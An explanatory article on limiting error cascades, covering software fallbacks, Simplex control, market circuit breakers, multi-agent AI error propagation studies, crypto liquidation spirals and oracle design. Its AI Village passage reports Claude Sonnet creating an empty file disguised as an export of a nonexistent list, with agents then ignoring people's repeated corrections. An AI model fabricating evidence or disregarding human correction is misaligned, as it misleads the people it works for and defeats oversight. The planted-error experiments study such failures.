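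Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero. Websites set to block likely bots therefore blocked real people. Zero was a harmful default because the rest of the system treated it as an actual score. A separate value meaning "unknown" would have let each site decide how to handle that traffic.

An automated test detected the problem within three minutes, but the main repair took about three hours. For a while the query produced good files on some runs and bad ones on others, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers first suspected an attack, but eventually stopped the faulty files and restored an earlier one by hand.

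Cloudflare reported in 2026, after finishing its repairs, that its software now automatically keeps the last good configuration if it can't read a new one. If there is no earlier configuration to use, each product either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. Cloudflare chose to let traffic through for the bot filter, but doing so would be reckless for a login page.

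No fallback is right everywhere:

| Fallback | Works for | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holding a payment or a patch | Stopping does harm, as in flying an aircraft or liquidating loans in a crash |
| Keep the last good value | Settings that change slowly | The true value has moved, as with yesterday's price after a crash |
| Switch to a simple trusted controller | Processes that must keep running | It reads the same bad input or takes over too late |

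### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a general design for the last of these fallbacks, called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine and performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The backup is a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, though it performs less well. A monitor, also simple enough to verify, switches to the backup when the machine comes close to a state from which the backup could no longer recover.

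Designers can calculate when the monitor must switch to the simple controller. Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse vehicle at 4 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres. If the monitor needs a quarter of a second to react, the vehicle covers another metre first. The monitor must therefore start the switch at least 5 metres from an obstacle, whatever the AI system plans to do.

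This approach is attractive for AI agents because engineers don't have to prove anything about the language model. For example, an agent could manage the cooling in a data centre, with an ordinary thermostat that turns the cooling to full above a set temperature. The engineers would need to verify only the thermostat and that temperature.

But the monitor and the simple controller need reliable inputs too. A thermostat that shares a faulty sensor with the agent gets the same bad readings. During its outage, Cloudflare moved two services to the older version of its software, which reduced the damage but didn't end it, because the older version had trouble with the same file.

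The design also assumes that the system can return to safety after a poor action. No backup controller can recall a payment or a leaked document, so the monitor has to check such actions before they happen. A lending contract could use part of the design, with a simple mode that accepts repayments and extra collateral but refuses new loans. It would still need a price to determine whether to liquidate existing loans.

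### Circuit breakers in stock markets

A stop rule can also respond to the behaviour of a whole system rather than to one input. Stock exchanges have widely used such rules, called circuit breakers, since the crash of October 1987. Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far, to give people time to think and place new orders.

In the United States, each stock has its own circuit breaker. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked. The rule set a band around the average price over the previous five minutes. For heavily traded securities, the band was normally 5% either way, and twice that just after the opening. If the best available price stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five minutes.

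These breakers went off far more often than usual on 24 August 2015, when the market opened in a panic. Trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of securities and trade like single stocks. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts in total, and ICI, the fund industry's association, notes that some came within a minute of reopening. A five-minute pause evidently didn't always bring back enough buyers.

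The safeguards also interfered with each other. The New York Stock Exchange opened many stocks late that day, which made it hard to value funds that held them. Late openings can't fully explain the funds' price swings, because the main fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply, and Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy found that trading was seven times as likely to pause in funds with the largest jumps in volume as in those with the smallest. Their study doesn't show whether the pauses helped.

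A separate breaker for the whole market pauses all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. It didn't go off, although the largest fund tracking the index was down 7.8% at its low. The official index fell only 5.2%, according to the staff report of the SEC, the US market regulator, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened in New York, which meant the breaker itself was relying on stale data. The fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so it isn't clear that a 15-minute halt would have helped.

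In a 2026 filing with the SEC, the exchanges say that the single-stock limits have reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades, but this is weak evidence on its own because the exchanges run the system. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) finds that academic results on circuit breakers in general are mixed and lean slightly against them.

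China's experience was worse. Its market-wide breaker took effect in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and added to volatility.

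### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

One explanation for China's failure is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being locked in, and their selling brings the halt closer. The pause and the closure for the day were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had a strong reason to sell at once.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply and a halt becomes more likely as the price nears the trigger. The paper's market data support this prediction. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much serves to share risk.

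Other evidence conflicts. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect under daily limits on single stocks. Trading calmed down as prices neared the limit, especially when they were falling. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) did find a magnet effect near single-stock limits, and on one measure it grew sixfold as the index came within three percentage points of the market-wide trigger. That result rests on a small group of stocks. The type of rule may explain part of the disagreement, because investors can still trade at the limit price when a stock hits its limit but cannot trade at all during a market-wide closure.

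The theory in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts less of a rush if the halt depends on volatility instead of a fixed price, presumably because traders then have no single price to race towards.

A magnet effect occurs only when participants can see the stop coming and gain by acting first. If a company's software pauses its refund agent after ten suspicious refunds, honest customers don't know the count and gain nothing by hurrying. Depositors do have a reason to hurry when they can see that a lending protocol's daily withdrawal limit is nearly used up, and so do trading agents that share a limit. In those systems, the operator could remove the advantage of being first by dividing the remaining allowance among everyone who asks within a set time. The operator also has to protect the stop because someone may profit from triggering it, as MakerDAO feared with its power to freeze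 prices.

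## How one error spreads through a chain of agents

Caps and fallbacks limit the harm that one consumer does directly. But most consumers are also producers, so an error that gets past one set of guards can cause errors elsewhere. Such a cascade can take two forms. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, along with any error in it. For example, a research agent might give a wrong figure to a writing agent, which puts it in a report that a third agent emails to customers. In a loop, an action changes the input to the next action, as when a forced sale lowers the price that decides whether to force more sales.

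### The arithmetic of a ten-step chain

Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent, the job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a check at every handoff catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

That improvement depends on how the check treats correct outputs and on what a repair involves:

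| Arrangement | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
| Check at each handoff, repairing 80% of errors | 90% |
| The same, but the check also spoils 4% of correct outputs | 61% |
| Check at each handoff, rerunning a step once if it looks wrong | 89% |
| One check at the end, rerunning the whole job once if it looks wrong | 79% |

In the last two rows, the check notices 80% of errors and nobody checks the rerun. A small rate of harmful "repairs" cancels nearly all the benefit, because far more outputs are correct than wrong. Checking early also helps when the only fix is to rerun the work, since a rerun of all ten steps is right only 60% of the time.

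The model leaves out a good deal. A later agent may correct an error without any formal check, or build on it and make it worse. Errors may also cluster. If a tenth of jobs are so hard that each step fails half the time, and steps in the other jobs never fail, steps are still 95% reliable on average, but 90% of jobs succeed without checks. But a checker that shares the agents' blind spots, as models often do, will catch fewer than 80% of their errors. If it catches only 20%, the success rate rises from 60% to just 66%.

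### Where the error enters

Experiments with real models show that an error does far more damage when every agent reads it than when only one does. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, connected agents in six ways, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which the agents exchange messages with one another. They used three Qwen models and questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and planted false facts in the agents' inputs. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the false fact, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

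The connections between agents also affected how much accuracy fell. With one of the smaller models, when all agents saw the error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a fixed number of feedback rounds. The largest model started with the highest accuracy but lost 21 to 33 percentage points when all agents saw the error, partly because its accuracy had further to fall.

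Yu and colleagues also developed a way to predict how far an error will spread, called REPA:

1. Run the same question twice, with and without the planted error.
2. Have a language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, for several kinds of error.
3. From about 100 such pairs, estimate how much of each difference the agent passes on.
4. Combine these estimates along the connections to predict the change in the final output.

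In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 80% of a difference and the next passes on 50%, then 40% reaches the end.

For the six workflows on HotpotQA, REPA's predicted ranking of how strongly each arrangement would react to a planted error had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A regression from the planted error to the final output that ignored the agents in between reached 0.47. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions the researchers assembled from ten sources, REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

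The method is much better at ranking than at predicting the size of the change. On HotpotQA, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. So it is more useful for deciding where to put a guard than for estimating how often a system will fail.

The researchers also tested that use by disabling selected agents' functions, which lowered accuracy from 32% to 17%, and then letting each repair method restore one agent's instructions. REPA's choice brought accuracy back to 31%. In another test, they supplied reference documents to the one agent that REPA picked. This raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Supplying documents to every agent cost nearly twice as much as supplying one, and was clearly more accurate on only one of the three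 models.

### When agents pass the error on

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put one false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some teams that included a reviewer. The planted statement almost guarantees that the first agent is wrong, so the experiment measures how errors spread but not how often they arise.

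In chains, the false notice moved along one agent at a time. In meshes, it reached nearly every agent within three steps. In stars, where a central agent directs the others, an error in the central agent reached the whole team every time, while an error in an outer agent spread to 9.7% of the team in the framework LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An error is therefore most dangerous in the central agent, so that is the best place for a check.

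Xie and colleagues describe the early spread with a condition borrowed from the study of epidemics. The error grows if

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one neighbour in a round, δ is the chance that it drops the error, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If each of six agents hears all the others, ρ is 5. The values fitted to the mesh were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the left side is 1.85, more than 70 times the right. The tiny δ matters most here, because it means that agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had it.

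The researchers call this condition a heuristic, and it doesn't work for every arrangement of agents. In a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition never holds, yet an error can still pass to every agent in turn.

They also tried correcting the error at different times. A correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. These figures show how much work someone may have to redo. The gap between them is largely due to elapsed time, so it isn't evidence that agents resist late corrections more strongly.

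### When later agents remove the error

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten general topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, with each model reading the earlier answers before writing its own. They scored every answer for unsupported claims, from 0 (none) to 1. In 250 three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the third.

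Some of this improvement comes from the choice of models. Each model apparently held the same place throughout the main runs, since the average scores in first and third place match the overall averages for GPT-5.3 and Llama-3-70B to six decimal places. The model with the fewest unsupported claims came last. In runs with a different order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 still scored about 0.33, better than the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored in first place. So perhaps half of the improvement came from the rewriting.

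The rewriting also removed correct material, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one model to the next and classed 55% of cases as corrections or partial corrections, 21% as errors that survived, 15% as deletions or overcorrections, and 7% as errors made worse. The deletions and overcorrections are the kind of harmful repair covered by the arithmetic above. A single model that looked up documents before answering had more unsupported claims than the three-model chain but higher accuracy, at 0.815.

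These results are compatible with the spread Xie and colleagues found. A model can compare a false claim about photosynthesis with what it learned in training. It has no such knowledge about where a company keeps its data, so it has little reason to doubt a notice that the data has moved. Later agents help when they have their own way to check a claim, but they mostly pass on claims they can't check.

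### What the defences achieved and cost

Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that agree with the record pass, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the evidence. The operator chooses one of three modes for handling claims the record neither supports nor contradicts. In fast mode, the filter forwards them with a warning label. In balanced mode, it verifies those from influential agents, and in strict mode it verifies them all.

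The researchers compared the filter with three other defences on three frameworks. They inserted false claims in messages and worded some of them as official notices. Agents believed these far more often than bare claims.

| Defence | Free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
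| Claim filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The bottom two defences appear to use few tokens only because the table averages token use over successful runs. They often stopped the error by halting the whole job, so an operator using the whole-message filter would need about nine attempts to get one usable result. Moving from fast to strict mode nearly triples token use and gives five more usable results per hundred runs, which is worthwhile only where an error would have serious consequences.

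Some settings had results well below these averages. On LangGraph, fast mode kept only 58% of runs free of the error in one series of tests, and in another no mode did better than 77%. The filter also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose, so a company without a reliable reference for its own facts should expect weaker results.

Detection alone barely helped. When the filter could find false claims but not block them or send them back, only 3% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2% with no defence. Runs with detection alone also used nearly five times as many tokens as runs with no defence.

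### Free text, shared models and separate organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists free text at the handoffs between agents as one of the conditions that make cascades more likely. In its example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't mention a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had sent a form instead, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

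Errors also spread more easily when agents share a base model, because an agent is less likely to notice an error it would have made itself. Cascades go unnoticed when each agent checks only its own part and nobody compares the final result with the original request. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

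Both conditions are harder to control when the agents belong to different organisations. A company can give its own agents different base models, but it can't tell which model a supplier's agent runs on unless a contract requires the supplier to disclose it. Forms also help less, because a field called "deadline" might mean the day of dispatch to one company and the day of arrival to the other, and both agents would accept the form as complete. Each company's logs cover only its own systems, so neither can trace an error all the way back. Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from agents within one organisation. It is reasonable to infer that they also apply across several, but few experiments have tested this.

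### The gain of a loop

In a loop, an error can grow without spreading to a new system. The clearest case is the liquidation spiral between lending markets and exchanges. A forced sale lowers the price, which makes more positions fail and leads to more forced sales.

The gain, g, is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. An initial sale S causes further sales of gS, which cause g²S, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is finite:

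total sales = S + gS + g²S + … = S ÷ (1 − g)

The gain is itself a product of two quantities:

g = fall in price per dollar sold × forced sales per unit of price fall

Suppose a sale of $100 million lowers the price by 1%, and every 1% fall forces another $50 million of sales. Each round of selling is then half the size of the one before, a gain of 0.5, and total sales reach $200 million. If buyers withdraw and the same sale lowers the price by 1.8%, the gain is 0.9 and total sales reach $1 billion. At a gain of 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until new buyers arrive or no positions remain to liquidate.

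Limits on action can lower the gain. If the rules allow the sale of only half of each failing position, each unit of price fall forces half as much selling, so the gain drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the total to about $182 million. Some of that reduction only postpones sales, because the remaining halves may fail later.

A false price can start a spiral just as a real price drop can, if the forced sales then move the price the system reads. The Aave liquidations of March 2026 didn't spiral this way, because a faulty cap, not trading, had set the price.

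### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on all Chinese imports, and crypto prices collapsed. The most quoted figure for the crash, $19 billion of liquidations, comes from the data firm CoinGlass. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* reports that about $19.3 billion of open interest and nearly 1.7 million traders were liquidated within 24 hours. Open interest is the size of the positions, which traders hold largely with borrowed money, so this is not the amount they lost. The figure also doesn't separate the selling caused by the news from the selling added by the spiral.

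Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, separated the shock from the spiral on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records every forced sale on a public blockchain. The gain there was only about 0.1 to 0.2. By the formula, the spiral added about 11% to 25% to the initial forced sales, so the shock itself did most of the damage.

One reason is that much of the forced selling never reached the market. Hyperliquid's backstop, which takes over failing positions, absorbed 63% of the forced selling. The exchange also used auto-deleveraging, which closes other traders' profitable positions to offset the failing ones. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of these closures across 75 coins that day. Auto-deleveraging keeps the gain low, but it closes the positions of traders who had done nothing wrong.

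A sale on Hyperliquid also pushes down prices on other exchanges, which can force sales there, so the gain across the whole market was probably higher. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on Binance, the largest exchange. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations.

Garcia Seuma also used the formula to estimate the gain in the run-up to seven crashes between 2022 and 2025, but the estimates did not predict how severe the crashes became. When each sale moved the price more, a given fall in price forced fewer sales, so the two quantities in the product tended to offset each other. Severity depended more on the size of the shock, how many positions lay in the price's path and how quickly buyers withdrew. During crashes, a trade's effect on the price rose three- to ninefold on average in Hyperliquid's main markets.

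### What happened to USDe on Binance

USDe is a token that its issuer, Ethena, means to keep at one dollar. Binance accepted it as collateral and valued it at the price on its own market. During the crash, that price fell to $0.65. A trader who had posted 10,000 USDe and needed $7,000 of collateral would have had only $6,500 by Binance's count, and Binance would have liquidated the position. If the liquidation then sold the USDe on the same market, it would have lowered the price used to value the next trader's collateral.

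Critics blame Binance for this. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* quotes Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly, who said Binance had its "oracle poorly implemented" and liquidated positions it shouldn't have. He added that the exchange was so unstable that professional traders couldn't move funds to close the gap with prices elsewhere, as they normally would.

Binance bases its defence on timing. According to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), the exchange said that the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, while USDe lost its dollar peg only after 21:36. In a later review, which MEXC summarises, Binance said that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before USDe lost its peg. But it also conceded that the price index for USDe and two other tokens gave too much weight to Binance's own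 order books until 22:15. CoinGecko (2026) described the exchanges as still feuding over the cause nearly four months later.

If Binance's times are right, USDe fell after the main crash and so can't have caused it. Qureshi's criticism still fits the liquidations that followed USDe's fall well. Binance's timeline is also consistent with his other complaint. The exchange says its transfer system began to fail at 21:18, two minutes before the low, so the failure may have deepened the crash even though it didn't start it.

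Binance paid $283 million to affected users within days, and cryptonewz (2026) puts the eventual total above $328 million. The exchange also added the tokens' redemption prices to its index and set a soft minimum price for USDe. A redemption price is what the issuer pays for a token, so forced sales on Binance don't lower it directly, which weakens the loop. The minimum price is a riskier guard because, if USDe lost its backing, Binance could keep valuing the collateral at more than anyone would pay.

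### Cascades among AI agents, seen and predicted

Most evidence on cascades among AI agents comes from experiments with planted errors, but Reid and colleagues describe a cascade that arose without one. The AI Village, a public project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents from several companies their own computers and a shared chat. In mid-2025, while four of the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list.

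The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The chain had become a loop, because the agents were relying on evidence they had produced themselves. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have given the agents something to check.

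Larger cascades, in which agents from many companies trigger one another, are still mainly a prediction. Reid and colleagues warn that many agents could react to the same signal at once and destabilise a market or exhaust a shared resource. In several of the systems they describe, people are still on one side of the exchange. Walmart's purchasing agents negotiate with human suppliers, and freight-booking agents deal largely with human carriers. Companies seldom publish failures they catch internally, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety.

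The crypto crash is an imperfect guide to such a cascade. Language models respond more slowly than trading bots, which leaves more time to intervene. But agents built on the same model may interpret the same news the same way and all sell at once, which would make the initial shock larger even if the gain stayed low.

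## What the guards cost in speed and missed action

A guard that stops errors from spreading also blocks or delays some correct inputs. A designer can compare the two effects by measuring both in the same unit, usually money.

### The expected cost of an acceptance bound

An acceptance bound costs money when it blocks correct inputs, and also when bad inputs are small enough to pass:

expected cost = false stops × cost of each + bad inputs under the bound × average loss from each

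Suppose a shop's agent orders stock using another model's demand forecasts. It holds an order whenever the forecast has changed by more than the bound, and an employee then spends $20 worth of time checking it. Each year the agent receives 1,000 correct forecasts and 20 wrong ones. The wrong ones show a false change of 0 to 100%, with every size equally likely. Each percentage point of false change costs the shop $2 if it can return surplus goods, and $20 if the goods are perishable.

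| Bound | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Total cost, returnable goods | Total cost, perishable goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | $4,000 | $4,005 | $4,050 |
| 10% | 80 | $1,600 | $1,620 | $1,800 |
| 20% | 20 | $400 | $480 | **$1,200** |
| 30% | 5 | $100 | **$280** | $1,900 |
| 50% | 1 | $20 | $520 | $5,020 |

With a 30% bound, about six wrong forecasts pass, with an average error of 15 points. They cost $180 if the goods are returnable and $1,800 if they aren't. The best bound in the table is therefore 30% for returnable goods and 20% for perishable ones. (The table leaves out the time spent checking wrong forecasts that the bound catches. That is at most $400 and doesn't change which bound is best.)

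Irreversible actions justify a tighter bound only if false stops cost little. If a false stop on perishable goods cost $200 instead of $20 because shelves stood empty, the best bound would be 30% again. Lending contracts face the same problem during a crash, when a wrongful liquidation and a missed one are both hard to undo.

A tighter bound is worthwhile if an attacker knows what the bound is. If all 20 wrong forecasts were just under it, the best bound would be 20% for returnable goods and 10% for perishable ones.

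### The price of an hour's delay

The cost of a delay depends on how far the true value is likely to move in the meantime. For a price, a standard estimate is:

typical error = yearly volatility × √(delay in years)

Volatility here is the standard deviation of price changes over a year. At 60% volatility, a price that is an hour old is typically off by 60% × √(1/8,760), or about 0.64%. The error grows with the square root of the delay, so a two-hour-old price is typically off by 0.91%. MakerDAO's prices are nearly that old just before each update.

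A lender has to cover more than the typical error, because the price moves further than that about a third of the time. Covering three times the typical error takes about 1.9% more collateral, or $385 on the $20,000 of ether in the first section's loan. Adding 1.9% for every borrower on Aave would tie up about $230 million more against the $11.89 billion in loans. If that money could earn 5% elsewhere, borrowers would give up more than $11 million a year.

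The formula estimates the error from delay only on ordinary days, because it assumes steady volatility. At a volatility of 60% a year, bitcoin's 10% fall in half an hour on 4 December 2026 would be about 22 times the typical error, so a lender that relied on the formula would treat such a fall as practically impossible.

### Replacing the delay with a trading fee

Sadeghi and Feinstein argue that lenders don't have to accept this drawback. They propose using the current price on a blockchain exchange, without averaging, and relying on the exchange's trading fee to deter manipulation.

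The attack takes place within one block. The attacker sells a large amount of the collateral token to push its price down, liquidates the loan at the false price, and then buys the tokens back. The exchange charges its fee on both trades, so the attack loses money if the fees exceed the gain from the liquidation.

In their example, the exchange pool holds 10,000 tokens and $28 million, and the loan is $32,000 against about 20 tokens. The loan is so well covered that the attacker has to sell about $5.1 million of tokens to make it fail. With a 0.3% fee, selling the tokens and buying them back costs about $34,000 by the paper's formulas, more than the whole loan. Sadeghi and Feinstein find that any fee above 0.17% makes the attack unprofitable.

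The 0.17% figure is cautious because the model assumes free flash loans and no transaction costs. But the model also assumes one loan, one pool and an attack that ends within one block. The pool in the example is very large compared with the loan, and a lending market may have thousands of loans that become eligible for liquidation at similar prices. An attacker can liquidate all of them after paying the fees once.

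Raising the fee to compensate could deter liquidators, who also pay it when they sell seized collateral. With a 5% bonus, they lose money once the fee exceeds about 4.8%, and with the 1% bonus that Aave pays in E-Mode, the limit is just under 1%. Above those limits they would stop liquidating, and bad debt would grow. Ordinary traders would also be paying for the lender's security. The proposal is therefore reasonable where the pool is much larger than the loans that depend on it, but in many lending markets it isn't.

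### The Pendle liquidations of August 2026

The Pendle platform splits an interest-bearing token into two parts. The principal token can be redeemed at full value on a set date, and the yield token collects the interest until then. When traders bid up the yield token, the principal token gets cheaper.

On the lending protocol Morpho, borrowers had posted principal tokens of reUSD, a dollar token, as collateral. Many had used the borrowed dollars to buy more principal tokens and borrowed against those too, until their health factors fell to 1.03 or less. According to The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million*, the main market had $52.2 million in loans, while the Pendle pool that helped price the collateral held only $8.97 million.

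The firm Steakhouse Financial had set up the price feed to use the lower of two figures. One was a 15-minute average of the market price in the pool. The other was a price calculated to rise at 6% a year and reach $1 on the redemption date, 10 December. On 25 August, with 107 days to go, the calculated price was about $0.982.

Early that morning, a wallet bought large amounts of the yield token, which cost only a few cents. Webacy's *Congratulations, Your Oracle Works. reUSD and Morpho Liquidations* (2026) estimates that about $320,000 of trading was enough to move the price. The principal token fell 2.8%, and the average then fell too. Within 14 minutes, liquidators carried out 33 liquidations and repaid $36.14 million of debt, and the lenders lost nothing.

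The $36 million is the size of the loans, not the borrowers' loss. Liquidators received 38.6 million principal tokens, worth $37.9 million by the formula, so borrowers lost about $1.8 million. At $0.9647 per token, a price the market average reached during the fall, the loss would be about $1.1 million.

An analyst known as 0scar concluded that the buyer and the main liquidator were the same entity, because the liquidator had paid the buyer's transaction fees several times. He estimated the profit at at least $360,000, and Webacy mentions estimates of up to $1.3 million. No company involved has called it manipulation, though the issuer of reUSD said it was investigating. If 0scar is right about the payments, the buyer probably meant to trigger the liquidations.

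A trading fee would not have deterred this. At 0.3%, the fee on $320,000 of trades is less than $1,000.

### A formula price or a market price

The formula alone would have prevented these liquidations, because it takes no input from the pool. Pendle now recommends it for lending, since the principal token's redemption value is known in advance, and suggests the market average only for uses that need a live price. Chaos Labs' *Introducing Pendle PT Risk Oracle*, which promotes a competing method, says the formula tends to price principal tokens too low, especially when yields are high or redemption is far off. That error reduces how much users can borrow, but nobody can exploit it by trading in the pool.

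The greater danger is that the underlying token loses its backing while the price given by the formula keeps rising. The Defiant describes a March 2026 exploit at Resolv, which issues a dollar token. A related token, wstUSR, was still valued at a fixed $1.13 while it traded at $0.63, and one lending protocol alone was left with more than $10 million of bad debt. But when the dollar token apxUSD lost its peg in June, prices on the related Morpho markets fell and loans were liquidated. Steakhouse Financial's *DeFi Markets Update 2026-06-10* (2026) reports more than $4 million of liquidations in one day and no bad debt.

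Pricing loans at the market price exposes borrowers to manipulation, while a formula can leave lenders with losses if the token really collapses. For a token with a known redemption value, it makes sense to use the formula for existing loans and the lower of the two prices for new ones. Someone then has to monitor the token's backing and lower the formula price if the backing weakens. Webacy suggests a similar combination, in which new borrowing stops when the two prices are far apart, while the lender looks for independent evidence.

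The market's size also needed a limit. Eight days before the liquidations, a user on Morpho's forum had pointed out that borrowers owed $55.9 million against $7.3 million of available liquidity. Even with an accurate price, liquidators could not have sold that much collateral in the pool during a real crisis.

### How far to trust an unreliable adviser

Choosing between a formula and a market price means choosing which source to trust. Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, in which a program receives predictions that may be wrong and must limit the damage when they are. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a revision of a paper first presented in 2018, works this out for a classic puzzle called ski rental.

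A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how many days the season will last. In hindsight, renting is cheaper if the season lasts less than 100 days, and buying is cheaper if it lasts more. Without a forecast, the safest fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice as much as the cheaper choice.

Now suppose a model predicts the length of the season. A skier who trusts it completely buys skis at once if it predicts 100 days or more, and otherwise rents all season. If the model predicts a short season and the skier ends up skiing for 1,000 days, renting costs $1,000 instead of $100, and the loss grows without limit as the season gets longer.

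Kumar and colleagues limit the loss with a setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust:

- If the prediction is 100 days or more, rent at first and buy on day 100 × λ.
- If it is under 100 days, keep renting, but buy on day 100 ÷ λ if the season lasts that long.

The total cost is then at most (1 + λ) times the best possible cost if the prediction is right, and at most (1 + 1/λ) times the best possible cost no matter how wrong the prediction is. With λ = 0.5 and a prediction of a long season, the skier buys on day 50, after paying $49 in rent. If the season is long, the total of $149 is about 1.5 times the best cost. If the season ends on day 50, the same $149 is about three times the $50 that renting would have cost.

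| λ | Limit if the prediction is right | Limit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the best cost | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11 times |

Choosing the buying day at random lowers both limits, to about 1.27 and 2.6 on average at λ = 0.5, provided nobody can see the random choice and change the season's length in response.

The theory doesn't assume anything about how often the predictor is right, so it can't choose λ. Past results can help. If the predictor is wrong with probability p, the average of the two limits is lowest at

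λ = √(p ÷ (1 − p))

For a predictor that is wrong 10% of the time, λ is 1/3. The limits are then 1.33 and 4, with an average of 1.6, which is better than the limit of 2 without a prediction. A predictor that is wrong half the time gives λ = 1, so the skier should ignore it.

Companies face the same choice when they check an AI agent's work. A company might pay a person $50 to check each report or pay $5,000 once for an automated test, using a model's prediction of the number of reports to decide. If λ = 0.5 and the model predicts more than 100 reports, the company should have people check the first 49 and then pay for the test.

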